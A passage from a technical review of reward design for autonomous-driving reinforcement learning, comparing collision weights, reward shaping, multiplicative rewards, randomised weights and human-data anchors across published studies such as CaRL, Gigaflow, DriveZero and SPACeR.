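The combination fails 38% less often than adversarial imitation on the hardest segments, but has no advantage over all segments. When Lu and colleagues trained on the full dataset instead of the hardest tenth, the combination was clearly worse on ordinary driving, failing 3.4% of the time against 2.5% for adversarial imitation. The safety reward therefore helped in situations with few recordings, but didn't help or did some harm where recordings were plentiful.

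The policy trained only on safety had the most failures in ordinary driving. It swerved and accelerated abruptly, and it covered less than three quarters of the distance that human drivers did. In one example, it slowed down in the middle of a junction and the car behind ran into it. The combined policy kept its speed and got through. These tests replayed logged traffic, so the car behind could not brake in response. That exaggerates the danger of slowing down, but the example still shows how a policy trained only on safety can cause a collision by hesitating.

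Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the adversarial policy by cause. The combined policy had fewer scrapes along the side of the car (8 against 16) and fewer road departures (2 against 8), both of which its reward penalises. But it had seven collisions after straying into another lane or merging badly, while the adversarial policy had none. The reward has no term for lanes. In another 15 of the combined policy's failures and six of the adversarial policy's, a replayed car hit the policy's car because the policy's car was no longer where the recorded one had been. If the samples are representative of the hardest 1%, these collisions with replayed cars happened in about 1.0% of segments under the combined policy and 0.6% under the adversarial one, even though the combined policy had fewer failures overall.

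The failure rate was lowest at an intermediate imitation weight. A small reward for progress made the cars drive much farther with little loss of safety, but a large one led to more failures.

### Raising the collision weight

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, varied the weight more systematically, using a model that simulates all the traffic in a scene. They first trained it to predict recorded movements and then fine-tuned it with the reward

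r = −(distance from the recorded position) − λ·(1 if the car overlaps another road user, otherwise 0).

When λ is 2, one step in collision carries the same penalty as being two metres further from the recorded position for one step. The collision score in the table is part of the realism score, and ADE is in metres.

| Version | Collision score | Realism score | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.544 | 0.490 | 6.33 |
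| λ = 0 | 0.834 | 0.590 | 2.41 |
| λ = 2 | 0.863 | 0.597 | 2.44 |
| λ = 5 | 0.844 | 0.595 | 2.84 |
| λ = 10 | 0.831 | 0.594 | 3.06 |

Most of the reduction in collisions came without any collision penalty. The original model drifted away from the recorded paths, and rewarding it for staying close to them corrected the drift. Because the recorded drivers hardly ever crashed, the same reward also kept the simulated cars apart, so human-like driving and safe driving agreed almost entirely in this case.

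A penalty of 2 improved the collision score a little more but reduced accuracy by three centimetres. Beyond that, raising the penalty moved the cars further from human paths without making them safer, and at 10 the collision score was slightly lower than with no penalty. This doesn't fit the optimum derived earlier, where a larger penalty should always mean fewer collisions. Peng and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in learning. The distance term gives information at every step, while collisions are rare and give a noisy signal, so weighting them heavily obscures the useful signal.

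Fine-tuning raised the overall realism score of a larger version of the model from 0.549 to 0.608, but the cars moved less like human drivers. The scores for speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration all fell, and the score for turning speed fell the most, from 0.502 to 0.455. The cars also collided less and stayed on the road more, which counts heavily in the overall score. Readers who check only that score can therefore miss a conflict between safety and human-likeness.

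### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent models start out much more realistic, and the conflict is smaller. When Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned a traffic model that already scored 0.7804 for realism, a reward with only collision and off-road terms lowered the score to 0.7786. Adding a term for distance from the recorded path brought it back to 0.7803. That term also raised the score for road and map behaviour from 0.912 to 0.916, even though the safety-only reward had already targeted road departures. The standard error of each realism score is below 0.0004, so the loss is probably real, but it is tiny. Fine-tuning also limited how far the model could move from its starting point, which would have kept any change small.

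Self-play agents start with no human data, so anchoring them to human driving has much more to correct. Cornelisse and colleagues compared agents trained with an anchor weight of zero and a weight of 0.075. Anchoring to 30 minutes of human driving raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725 and cut at-fault collisions among recorded traffic by two thirds, so on these measures the agents drove both more safely and more like humans. However, they left the road in 1.4% of drives, up from 0.6%.

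Collisions in which the agent was not at fault also changed. The last column of the table gives their share, calculated by subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions.

| Human data behind the anchor | All collisions | At fault | Not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
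| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The agents anchored to ten minutes of driving caused fewer collisions than those with no anchor, but were in more collisions overall. This is probably because agents without an anchor raced ahead of the traffic behind them, while the anchored ones drove more slowly and sometimes held up a replayed car that could not brake. Better anchors brought the overall rate back down, presumably because their agents kept closer to the recorded driver's pace. The margins on the published rates are around half a percentage point, so smaller differences in the last column could be chance, but the rise with the ten-minute anchor is too large to be explained that way.

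A driving model with a higher realism score can still collide more often. The most realistic model that Cornelisse and colleagues tested, an imitation model trained on the whole Waymo dataset, scored 0.755 for realism but caused collisions in 1.6% of drives, more than twice the rate of their anchored agents. Chang and colleagues' anchored agents crashed and left the road less often than the best imitation model, but they were also less realistic, scoring 0.741 against 0.766 overall and 0.411 against 0.490 on motion alone. Within one type of model, though, safety and realism improved together. From the weaker to the stronger of Chang and colleagues' two imitation models, the realism score rose from 0.720 to 0.766 and the collision rate fell from 17% to 6%.

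Comparing self-play agents with and without the anchor shows that some anchoring helps. It doesn't show which weight is best, or whether the same weight suits stop signs, merges and emergencies. The calculation with the rolling stop and the cut-in suggests that one weight won't suit them all.

### Which human driver to resemble

Much of the conflict comes from using recorded drivers as the standard. A designer could use careful drivers instead. Suppose careful drivers roll through the example stop sign 2% of the time, compared with 30% for recorded drivers. With β at 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the best policy would then roll through 0.3% of the time instead of 5.5%. If the new reference also gave the emergency swerve a 20% chance, instead of the 0.01% in the model of ordinary driving, the best policy would swerve 65% of the time at the same β. The policy would roll through the stop sign less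 often and fail to swerve less often without a lower β, so cutting in would not become more common.

Waymo has built a model of such a driver to test cars, not to train them. It introduced the model, ReD (Reference Driver), in June 2026 as a benchmark for how well its cars avoid crashes (Waymo, 2026). ReD represents a careful, competent driver who is paying attention to the road. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, represented an unimpaired driver watching the conflict, and mainly predicted when that driver would react. ReD also predicts whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both, and it can represent a driver who sees a risk coming and avoids the conflict altogether.

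Schumann and colleagues describe the research model behind it. The simulated driver doesn't know another car's exact position and speed, so it estimates them from how large the car appears and how fast that size is growing. It can't detect growth below a certain threshold. It then predicts a set of possible paths for the other car and checks its current plan against them. A plan does badly if it is likely to end in a collision, leave the lane, lose too much speed, need harsh steering or braking, or leave too little safety margin. Poor results accumulate as "surprise", and the driver makes a completely new plan only when the total crosses a threshold. This produces a human-like delay before the reaction. The driver considers a limited number of new plans, and the model allows 0.2 seconds for moving a foot between the pedals.

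Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match how people behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a third situation, in which a car from a side road fails to give way. The model closely reproduced when people reacted, what they chose to do and how they did it. Since the settings come from people's measured responses, "careful" here mostly means that the driver is alert, not that it reacts faster than a person could.

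This makes ReD a stricter standard than average driving but a less complete one than a model of all traffic. Schumann and colleagues tested it on three kinds of conflict, programmed the relevant traffic norms separately for each, and assumed that the other car does not respond to what the driver does. Its list of things that make a plan bad also resembles the terms of a hand-written driving reward. If a designer trained a car to maximise agreement with ReD, the car could learn to exploit any mistake in that list, as with other proxies. The risk is smaller if ReD is used only as a benchmark and the car never trains on it.

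## Rewriting the reward to leave fewer loopholes

An agent anchored to human driving gains less from exploiting a flaw in the reward, but the flaw remains. Designers have also tried to remove such flaws by changing the reward formula while keeping the same learning algorithm.

### Shaping that cancels out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of reward shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher in more promising situations. For a step from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

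F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a drive of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a drive ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the drive started, not on how the agent drove.

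The bicycle agent that rode in circles received a reward for approaching its goal and no penalty for moving away. If the reward instead came from a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal in metres, a full lap would earn exactly zero without discounting. With γ at 0.99 and the goal 50 metres away, standing still forever would earn no more than riding to the goal. It earns 0.5 at every step, but the discounted total is 50, the same as for reaching the goal. A lap earns the same as waiting in place for the same time, so any difference between them must come from the rest of the reward.

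The distance term in the 2017 CARLA reward is an undiscounted difference in potential, where the potential is the metres covered, but a car that crashes after 500 metres keeps its 500 points. If the final potential were set to zero, as the rule requires, the car would lose those points when it crashed. A car that completed a 1,000-metre route would also lose its 1,000 points on arrival, so the designer would have to add a separate, explicit reward for arriving and penalty for crashing.

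Potential-based shaping fixes only problems caused by the shaping itself. It adds the same amount to the return for arriving, crashing and staying parked, so the indifference point doesn't move, and a car can still swing round the end of a red-light line if nothing else in the reward prevents it. Many common shaping terms also lack the required form. For example, a reward at every step for being near the lane centre is not a difference in potential between one step and the next. Rewritten in that form, it would reward a car for moving towards the centre and penalise it equally for moving away, so a racing car could take the fastest line through a bend with no net penalty. The guarantee covers only the best possible policy, though, and training may stop at a different one.

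### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built a reward around a single aim, completing the route:

r = c × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Here c is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one step, so a whole drive offers 100 points. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that drops below 1 while the car breaks a soft rule. For example, the speeding factor falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the limit to 8 km/h above it. Another factor is 0.5 if the car would hit something within a second at current speeds, and another is 0 if the car is on the pavement or in an oncoming lane. Hard violations, such as collisions, leaving the road and running a red light, end the drive. T is a final penalty of 1 for collisions and red lights, and 0 for everything else.

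An example shows how multiplying differs from subtracting. On a 1 km route, a 100-metre stretch is worth 10 points. Suppose a car takes ten steps a second and breaks a soft rule for the whole stretch. The table gives its reward for the stretch.

| Penalty | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.05 per step | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Subtract 0.15 per step | −5 | 2.5 | 0 |
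| Multiply by 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A penalty subtracted at each step adds up to less if the car hurries, because the car then breaks the rule for fewer steps. If the designer raises the penalty to compensate, driving at 10 m/s earns less than standing still, and an untrained car that can't yet avoid breaking the rule learns to park. Multiplying the reward for progress by a factor instead reduces it by the same share at any speed and never makes it negative. When the factor is 0, no amount of progress can offset the violation.

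Multiplying the progress reward by penalty factors also leaves a loophole. A stationary car earns no progress reward for a factor to reduce, so a car that braked too harshly to a halt would go unpenalized. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the comfort and imminent-collision factors in force for the next 500 steps in CARLA.

The reward also still fails the second check of Knox and colleagues, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, while one that never leaves earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that a policy early in training would not score lower for setting off than for staying put. A car that crashes therefore loses mainly the reward for the rest of the route, and discounting shrinks that loss. At 10 m/s the car earns 0.1 per step, and with their discount factor of 0.99 the whole road ahead is worth only about 10 points. Waiting three seconds for a gap in traffic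 lowers this to 7.4. Pulling out at once has the higher expected return unless the risk of a crash exceeds about 24%.

### Why summed rewards got stuck

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, a widely used CARLA planner trained with PPO. Hand-written rules calculate a desired speed, position and heading, and Roach's reward adds up separate terms for how close the car is to each. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. CARLA's lights are red for much longer than they are green, and some agents learned to sit through the green phase and wait for the next red one. Many stopped doing this with more training but still slowed down at green lights. One slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached, then sped up to 5 m/s after passing the light. A reward for route completion gives the car nothing for waiting.

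A larger mini-batch also had opposite effects under the two rewards. The mini-batch is the number of driving steps that PPO averages over before it adjusts the network. The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

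A parked car scores well on position and heading under Roach's reward and loses only the speed term. A car that has learned to accelerate but not to steer loses the other two terms as well, so a policy has to pass through lower returns to get from parking to competent driving. Small batches give noisy updates, which can push a policy through this stage by chance, while larger batches average out the noise. Jaeger and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and slower learning may explain part of the result. If both runs used the same ten million steps, as the published settings suggest, the larger-batch run had a quarter as many updates. By the end of that run, the Roach agent had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer.

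Batch size matters because large batches let many simulators run in parallel. With 300 million steps and a mini-batch of 16,384, the driving score rose from 31 to 64.

### What CaRL achieved

These scores come from a test with 36 routes of 1 to 2 km and staged emergencies. The trained policy, also named CaRL, scored 64, against 22 for Roach and 62 for the best imitation planner. It hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it had advance information about which emergency was coming and special rules for some of them.

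On the Val14 set of nuPlan scenes, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 in log replay and 90.6 with reacting traffic. The best earlier learned planner scored 89.6 and 82.7, and the best rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1.

Jaeger and colleagues had to change the reward for nuPlan, where every scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car has already finished its route. Once the car finished, it could lose no more reward, so agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and paid less attention to collisions. The revised reward gives 60 of its 100 points for getting through the scene without a hard violation. They also made an exception to their principle of rewarding what the car achieves rather than how it does so. One of the soft factors penalises distance from the lane centre, because without it the agent ignored lanes and drove unnaturally.

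Most of CaRL's remaining infractions in CARLA come from missing motorway exits or being hit from behind by cars that run a red light. In one example, it was hit because it accelerated too slowly to get clear. In nuPlan, it has trouble with pedestrians, who don't react to it.

A benchmark can favour a particular reward. Jaeger and colleagues trained another version for nuPlan, whose reward added comfort, speed and imminent collisions to progress in the same proportions as the nuPlan score. With twice as much training, it gained about 2.5 points in both kinds of traffic. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same design made driving worse because a parked car receives the full comfort and speed rewards. In nuPlan, the car can't avoid driving because it starts each scene at the recorded driver's speed.

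### Many terms with random weights

Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play* (2025), keeps many reward terms. Instead of searching for the right weights, it gives each simulated car a random set. The policy observes these weights, so its driving styles range from putting collision avoidance above almost everything else to giving it almost no priority. After training, the designer picks a style by choosing the weights.

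The Tartu reward of Sisask and colleagues follows this recipe. In the table, C is the random weight and v is the speed in metres per second.

| Event | Reward | Range of C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 | fixed |
| Hitting a vehicle | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | −C(1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a red light's line | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating or braking harder than 3 m/s², or cornering as hard | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
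| Keeping to the lane centre | up to 0.08C per step | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Pointing the wrong way along a lane | down to −C per step | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving forwards at 2.5 m/s or more | up to 0.00025 per step | fixed |

Random weights can leave a loophole for some of the cars. A car with the highest weight loses 0.5 for driving against the direction of a lane for two seconds, twice what it gets for a waypoint, while a car with the lowest weight loses 0.0005. The second car can therefore swing round the end of a red-light line with almost no penalty, and both cars share one network. Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its maximum for their CARLA tests and still saw the detour, possibly because the policy had learned it under weaker weights.

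Gigaflow's own results are much better. Its driving scores on three sets of CARLA routes were 92 to 99, while the two Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30. On nuPlan's Val14 scenes with reacting traffic, it scored 93.8. Its results on Waymo scenes are harder to interpret because public Waymo data lack the planned route, so the policy received the lane that the human driver had used. Jaeger and colleagues point out that this gives away part of the answer.

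The CaRL paper also criticises random reward weights because Gigaflow has to learn many policies at once, and someone still has to tune the weights afterwards to get a good driver. Gigaflow trained on a trillion steps, whereas the version of CaRL tuned for nuPlan scored 93.1 on the same test after a billion. The gap in computing effort is much smaller than the gap in steps, because Gigaflow's simulator is far faster and its step count includes every car in a scene.

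Cornelisse and colleagues call this kind of reward engineering, together with randomising the simulator, "brittle and labor-intensive", and use a small amount of human data instead. The Tartu team followed the recipe closely and got far lower scores. But its policies also used smaller networks and were trained on different maps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward or confirm that the recipe is brittle.

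Other groups have criticised Gigaflow's traffic rather than its reward. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps with vehicles that all obey the same dynamics. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics and rewards.

*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* mixes cars with articulated lorries. It too has eight reward terms, but their weights are the same for every vehicle. Each vehicle instead receives its own goal, target speed and acceleration limit, so a user can ask for a slow lorry directly without working out which reward weights would produce one. During training, the reward for progress fades to zero while the collision penalty rises from 1 to 2.69, much as Knox and colleagues had suggested.

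The policy trained only on invented scenes. On 512 recorded scenes from German motorways, 96.3% of its vehicles reached their goals without causing a collision with another vehicle. The figure was 26.6% for an earlier self-play method designed for city traffic, and 43.7% when that method used the newer network. Without the gradual changes to the reward and the traffic, the policy's success rate fell to 83.9% and collisions with the road edge rose from 1.2% to 7.8%.

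The published formulas contain at least two possible loopholes. The first is that they penalise only the vehicle at fault for a collision, which they define as the one behind, so a vehicle that cuts in sharply gets no penalty if it is hit from behind. The second is the large penalty for missing the target speed. If the formula uses metres per second, a vehicle travelling 10 m/s too slowly loses 0.7 per step, and four such steps outweigh the final collision penalty. A vehicle that has to brake for an obstacle might then get a higher total reward by hitting it. The trained vehicles collided with others in only 0.7% of cases, so either they seldom faced that choice or the code scales the penalty differently.

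### Penalising danger before a crash

A collision penalty arrives only after the mistake that caused it. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, added a penalty that grows as a car gets too close to something. For two vehicles travelling in the same direction it is

risk = [ (x/a)⁴ + (y/b)² + 1 ]⁻⁴,

where x and y are the gaps between the vehicles lengthwise and sideways, and a and b are the gaps that the designer considers safe. Directly behind another car, the risk is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the safe gap and 0.06 at the full gap. (The published formula makes y negative when two cars overlap sideways, as they do in a single lane, and squaring that would put the risk close to zero. The code presumably counts an overlap as zero.)

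The reward uses this formula twice. One version has fixed gaps of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The other calculates the safe gap from a worst case, adapted from a set of safe-distance rules known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The car ahead, travelling at speed u, brakes as hard as it can, B. The agent's car, at speed v, accelerates at rate A for a reaction time ρ and then brakes gently at rate b′. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of

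vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/2b′ − u²/2B.

With the published settings and both cars at 6 m/s, this distance is 7.4 metres. When the cars' paths cross, the reward uses the time left before a collision instead.

Abouelazm and colleagues also wanted to stop cars from hitting an obstacle just to escape the penalties for waiting behind it. They removed the penalty for running out of time, but a smaller penalty for waiting remains in the term for missing the desired speed, which subtracts 0.125 per step when the car is stationary. With a discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to at most 12.5, while even the gentlest collision carries a penalty of 25, so this term alone would not make a crash worthwhile.

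They trained agents to cross junctions without traffic lights, with and without the risk penalty. Each cell gives the result without the penalty first.

| Share of maximum traffic | Collided | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 75% | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 100% | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

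Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, and more cars reached their goals. But cars that had almost never left the road now did so in up to one drive in eight. Abouelazm and colleagues say this was necessary to keep a safe distance. That conflicts with their reward, which sets a penalty of 50 for leaving the road and about 42 for a collision at 4 m/s. The agents may not have learned to keep their distance and stay on the road at the same time. More than a third of cars still crashed in full traffic, so the experiment shows that earlier warnings help a weak driver but gives little evidence about whether they would help a good one.

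### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward function as computer code. In *AutoReward* (2024), the model receives a description of the simulator and the task and writes a first version. An agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *REvolve* (2024) keeps a population of reward functions. People compare clips of the trained agents, and the model alters and combines the functions that produced the driving they preferred. In tests on a simulated car and two robot tasks, agents trained on the evolved rewards did better than those trained on the baseline rewards.

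Both loops automate the trial and error that Knox and colleagues consider a warning sign, and the resulting code may work well only under the conditions of the loop's own tests. Human judges improve on automatic statistics because they see the driving itself and can reject a car that circles or stalls, but they will still miss rare faults. If a car runs a red light on 1% of its drives, someone who watches 20 clips has an 82% chance of never seeing it happen. Trying more reward functions makes this worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one whose faults don't appear in the clips.

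The loop could rely less on guesswork if it also tested the reward code before training. A program can calculate the returns for arriving, crashing and staying parked in well under a second, and reject any reward that ranks them wrongly.

### Outscoring the recorded driver

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) has two parts. DriveRL is a policy that sees the exact positions of everything around it and learns by reinforcement learning in scenes from nuPlan. A second network then learns to drive from camera images by copying DriveRL. DriveRL's reward combines several of the ideas above:

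r = h + g + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆)/110

The hard penalty h is −1 for a collision and about −2, depending on speed, for leaving the road. Either event ends the drive and cancels the other terms for that step. The bonus g is 0.5, given once for reaching the goal. The six scores q lie between 0 and 1 and cover crossing lanes, keeping to the lane centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A training drive has 110 steps, so perfect scores earn 1 point in total.

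Unlike CaRL's, this product is not multiplied by progress, so a car that stands still with perfect scores receives the full product. This changes how crashing ranks against staying parked. The table leaves out discounting and assumes each car drives perfectly until it crashes.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Never leaving | Arriving | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL in CARLA | 49 | 0 | 100 | none |
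| CaRL in nuPlan | 49.6 | 60 | 100 | 0.21 |
| DriveRL | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

DriveRL's reward passes the check that most published driving rewards fail, and its indifference point is close to that of the 2017 junction reward. The reward for parking can be this generous presumably because cars in nuPlan scenes are already moving when the drive starts.

DriveRL learns from scratch, and no part of its reward compares its path with a human's. But human driving still guides the training, because each goal is a place the recorded driver later reached.

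DriveRL averages 93.57 over six nuPlan tests, compared with 83.08 for a replay of the recorded human drive. It averages 93.01 without the search that tries out 64 possible actions at each step. The three log-replay tests give a fairer comparison than the three with reacting traffic, where the replayed car can't respond when other cars depart from the recording.

| Log-replay test | Recorded drive | DriveRL | DriveRL with search |
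|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.53 | 95.16 | 95.54 |
| Test14-hard | 85.96 | 89.97 | 91.13 |
| Test14-random | 94.03 | 94.50 | 95.93 |

Here the average lead shrinks from 10.5 points to 3.0. Part of the remaining lead comes from the simulator's standard controller, which follows the human path inaccurately. Jaeger and colleagues replayed the Val14 drives with a better controller and got a score of 96.24, higher than DriveRL's best result. Most of the points the recorded drivers still lost were for speeding and passing close to other road users.

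The nuPlan score also doesn't penalize running red lights, and neither does the reward of the DriveRL version that scored 93.57. In a separate, smaller training run, the developers added a penalty for it. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03% in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light, but all six scores dropped, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. A team that chose its reward by nuPlan score alone would have rejected the penalty. *DriveZero* reports the violation rate separately for this reason.

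The camera-based planner, too, slightly outscored the human driver, with a PDM score of 95.3 to 94.8 on the NAVSIM benchmark. Its advantage came entirely from progress, where it scored 92.5 and the human 87.5. The human scored 100 on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, while the planner scored between 97.3 and 99.4. In *DriveZero*'s example scenes, the human hesitates or waits although the road ahead looks clear, while the planner drives on and scores higher for it, regardless of why the human waited.

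## Anchoring the agent to human driving data

Rewriting a reward closes the loopholes that a designer finds or foresees. Anchoring is meant to close the rest by penalising the agent for any behaviour that human drivers rarely show.

### Why self-play invents its own conventions

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe against everybody. Drivers, however, can all gain by following the same convention, and there are often several that work. Suppose two cars meet on an unmarked road, and each can keep to its left or its right. If both make the same choice, they pass and earn 1 each. If not, they crash and lose 1 each. A population that keeps left earns as much as one that keeps right, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that self-play gives agents no reason to prefer either. Agents that learned to keep left would pass copies of themselves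 safely but crash into every driver who keeps right.

Copies of an agent can also come to depend on each other's fast reactions. If two cars brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap equal to its speed times its reaction time. At 15 m/s, a copy that reacts within 0.1 seconds needs 1.5 metres, while a person who takes 1.5 seconds needs 22.5 metres. Agents trained only with copies of themselves may therefore cut in too closely for a human driver behind them to react in time.

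Even with a small weight, a human anchor can determine which convention agents learn if it is present from the start. When a share x of the population keeps left, keeping left earns 4x − 2 more than keeping right. Early in training x is about one half, so the difference is about zero and even a tiny penalty for departing from human habits leads the population to keep right. Once everybody keeps left, an agent that switches alone loses 2. If the human model keeps right 99% of the time, the KL divergence from it (with the policy first) is 4.61 for always keeping left and 0.01 for always keeping right, so switching is worthwhile only if the weight on the divergence exceeds 2/4.6, or about 0.43. This may be why the driving studies, which apply the anchor from the first step of training, get large effects from small weights.

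### The method step by step

1. Recover what the human drivers did. The recordings contain positions but not pedal or steering inputs, so a program works backwards through the simulator's model of vehicle movement to find the action that leads from each position to the next.
2. Fit a network to these actions by imitation learning. For every observation, it gives each possible action a probability.
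3. Freeze this network, which now serves as the anchor.
4. Train a new policy from random parameters by self-play on a plain reward, and penalise it for departing from the anchor.

In the form that Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced to driving, the last step minimises, apart from a scaling factor,

PPO loss + λ · D(π_ref‖π),

where π_ref is the anchor, π is the new policy and λ is the weight of the penalty. Training measures the divergence in the situations that the new agent gets into, including many that no recording contains. Because the penalty is part of the loss and not of the reward, it acts only on the action probabilities of the current step. The agent does not plan ahead to avoid later penalties, as it does to collect later rewards. After training, the policy drives without the anchor.

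### Human-regularised PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky called their 2024 version human-regularised PPO. They fitted the anchor to 200 Waymo scenes, about 30 minutes of driving, and rewarded agents only for reaching their goals. Their simulator ran at about 2,000 steps per second, so training for 140 million steps took five days, and the agents were still improving when training ended. The table gives results on 10,000 new scenes.

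| Agents | Reached goal among copies | Collided among copies | Reached goal among recordings | Collided among recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 49% | 14.1% | 44% | 14.4% |
| Self-play alone | 86% | 8.9% | 67% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 87% | 6.4% | 76% | 14.7% |

When recorded human drivers replaced the copies, the collision rate of the unanchored agents tripled. The anchored agents' collision rate also rose, but only to about that of the anchor itself, and they reached their goals far more often than the anchor did.

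These averages understate the effect because about 73% of recorded paths cross no other car's path. When an unanchored agent's path did cross another car's, the agent collided 40–65% of the time in the training scenes. The anchored agents' collision rate stayed within 5 to 8 percentage points of their rate among copies of themselves.

The anchor's benefit is doubtful when agents drive among copies of themselves. Cornelisse and Vinitsky repeated the training ten times from different random starts on 50 scenes, and the anchored agents collided in 5.0% of drives on average, compared with 3.3% for the unanchored ones. They don't say what traffic they tested the agents in, but collision rates this low suggest it was copies of the agents. The anchor therefore seems to help agents drive alongside people, without making them better drivers in general.

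The agents did not copy all of the anchor's mistakes. Replaying the recovered human actions took more than 12% of cars off the road, because of sensor noise and because the simulator rounds each action to one of 651 options. The anchored agents left the road in only 2–4% of drives. A car that left the road could no longer reach the goal, so the reward discouraged this mistake and counteracted the anchor. The reward does not cover most aspects of driving style, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky left open whether a KL penalty can make up for everything a reward omits.

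### A larger reference model

In October 2025, Chang and colleagues replaced the small anchor with a traffic model of 3.2 million parameters, trained on about 500,000 scenes. This reference model receives the whole scene as input, while each agent, a network of about 65,000 parameters, receives only its own surroundings. Both assign probabilities to the same 200 short movements, so their outputs can be compared directly during training. One pass through the reference model gives a separate distribution for every car at every step. The comparison therefore shows which car departed from human behaviour and when, whereas a crash penalty arrives late and may result from another car's mistake.

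The agents trained for a billion steps. The table compares them with two other kinds of self-play agent and two imitation models. One of the imitation models, CAT-K, is also the reference model.

| Model | Realism score | Motion part of score | MinADE (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 0.327 | 12.7 |
| Human-regularised PPO | 0.716 | 0.341 | 12.3 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 4.1 |
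| SMART (imitation) | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1.8 |
| CAT-K (imitation) | 0.766 | 0.490 | 1.5 |

SPACeR came much closer to human driving than the other self-play agents, though not as close as its own reference model. Its gain over plain self-play was larger with pedestrians and cyclists, from 0.648 to 0.729. It also simulated 212 scenes per second on one graphics processor, compared with 22 for the imitation models.

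Human-regularised PPO hardly helped in this comparison, even though Chang and colleagues trained its anchor on the full dataset. This doesn't prove that only a large reference model works, because they gave the penalty a weight of just 0.01 after higher weights made training unstable. In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues raised realism by 0.045 with an anchor fitted to 30 minutes of driving, using a weight of 0.075 and 20 times as many training steps.

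The quality of the reference model also mattered less than might be expected. When Chang and colleagues used a reference model with only 0.3 million parameters, which scored 0.636 for realism, the agents still scored 0.732. The agents had trained in closed loop and, unlike the reference model, were penalised for crashing and leaving the road.

Chang and colleagues also found that anchored agents no longer needed a reward for reaching the goal. Dropping that reward removes one cause of reward hacking, because discounting it makes self-play agents rush. The reference model already contains the human tendency to keep moving at a normal pace.

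Chang and colleagues propose using agents like SPACeR's as traffic for testing other planners. Across a few dozen planners, log-replay scores correlated less with scores in SPACeR traffic than with scores in CAT-K traffic, and they interpret this as a sign that their agents react more to the planner being tested. But unrealistic traffic would lower the correlation too, so their interpretation needs support from a test with real drivers.

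### Which distribution comes first

Chang and colleagues put the policy first in the divergence, while both studies led by Cornelisse put the human model first. Putting the human model first preserves more of people's bad habits, as the formulas for the best policy showed. The order also matters when the human model is wrong about situations absent from its training data.

Suppose a car needs to brake hard, but the anchor gives hard braking a probability of one in 100 million because its 30 minutes of data contain no example. For an agent that brakes hard 90% of the time, the divergence is 16.3 with the policy first, but only 2.3 with the human model first. If the anchor's probability were 10⁻²⁰, the first value would rise to 41 and the second would stay at 2.3. Putting the policy first can therefore impose a very large penalty on a necessary manoeuvre that is missing from the anchor's data.

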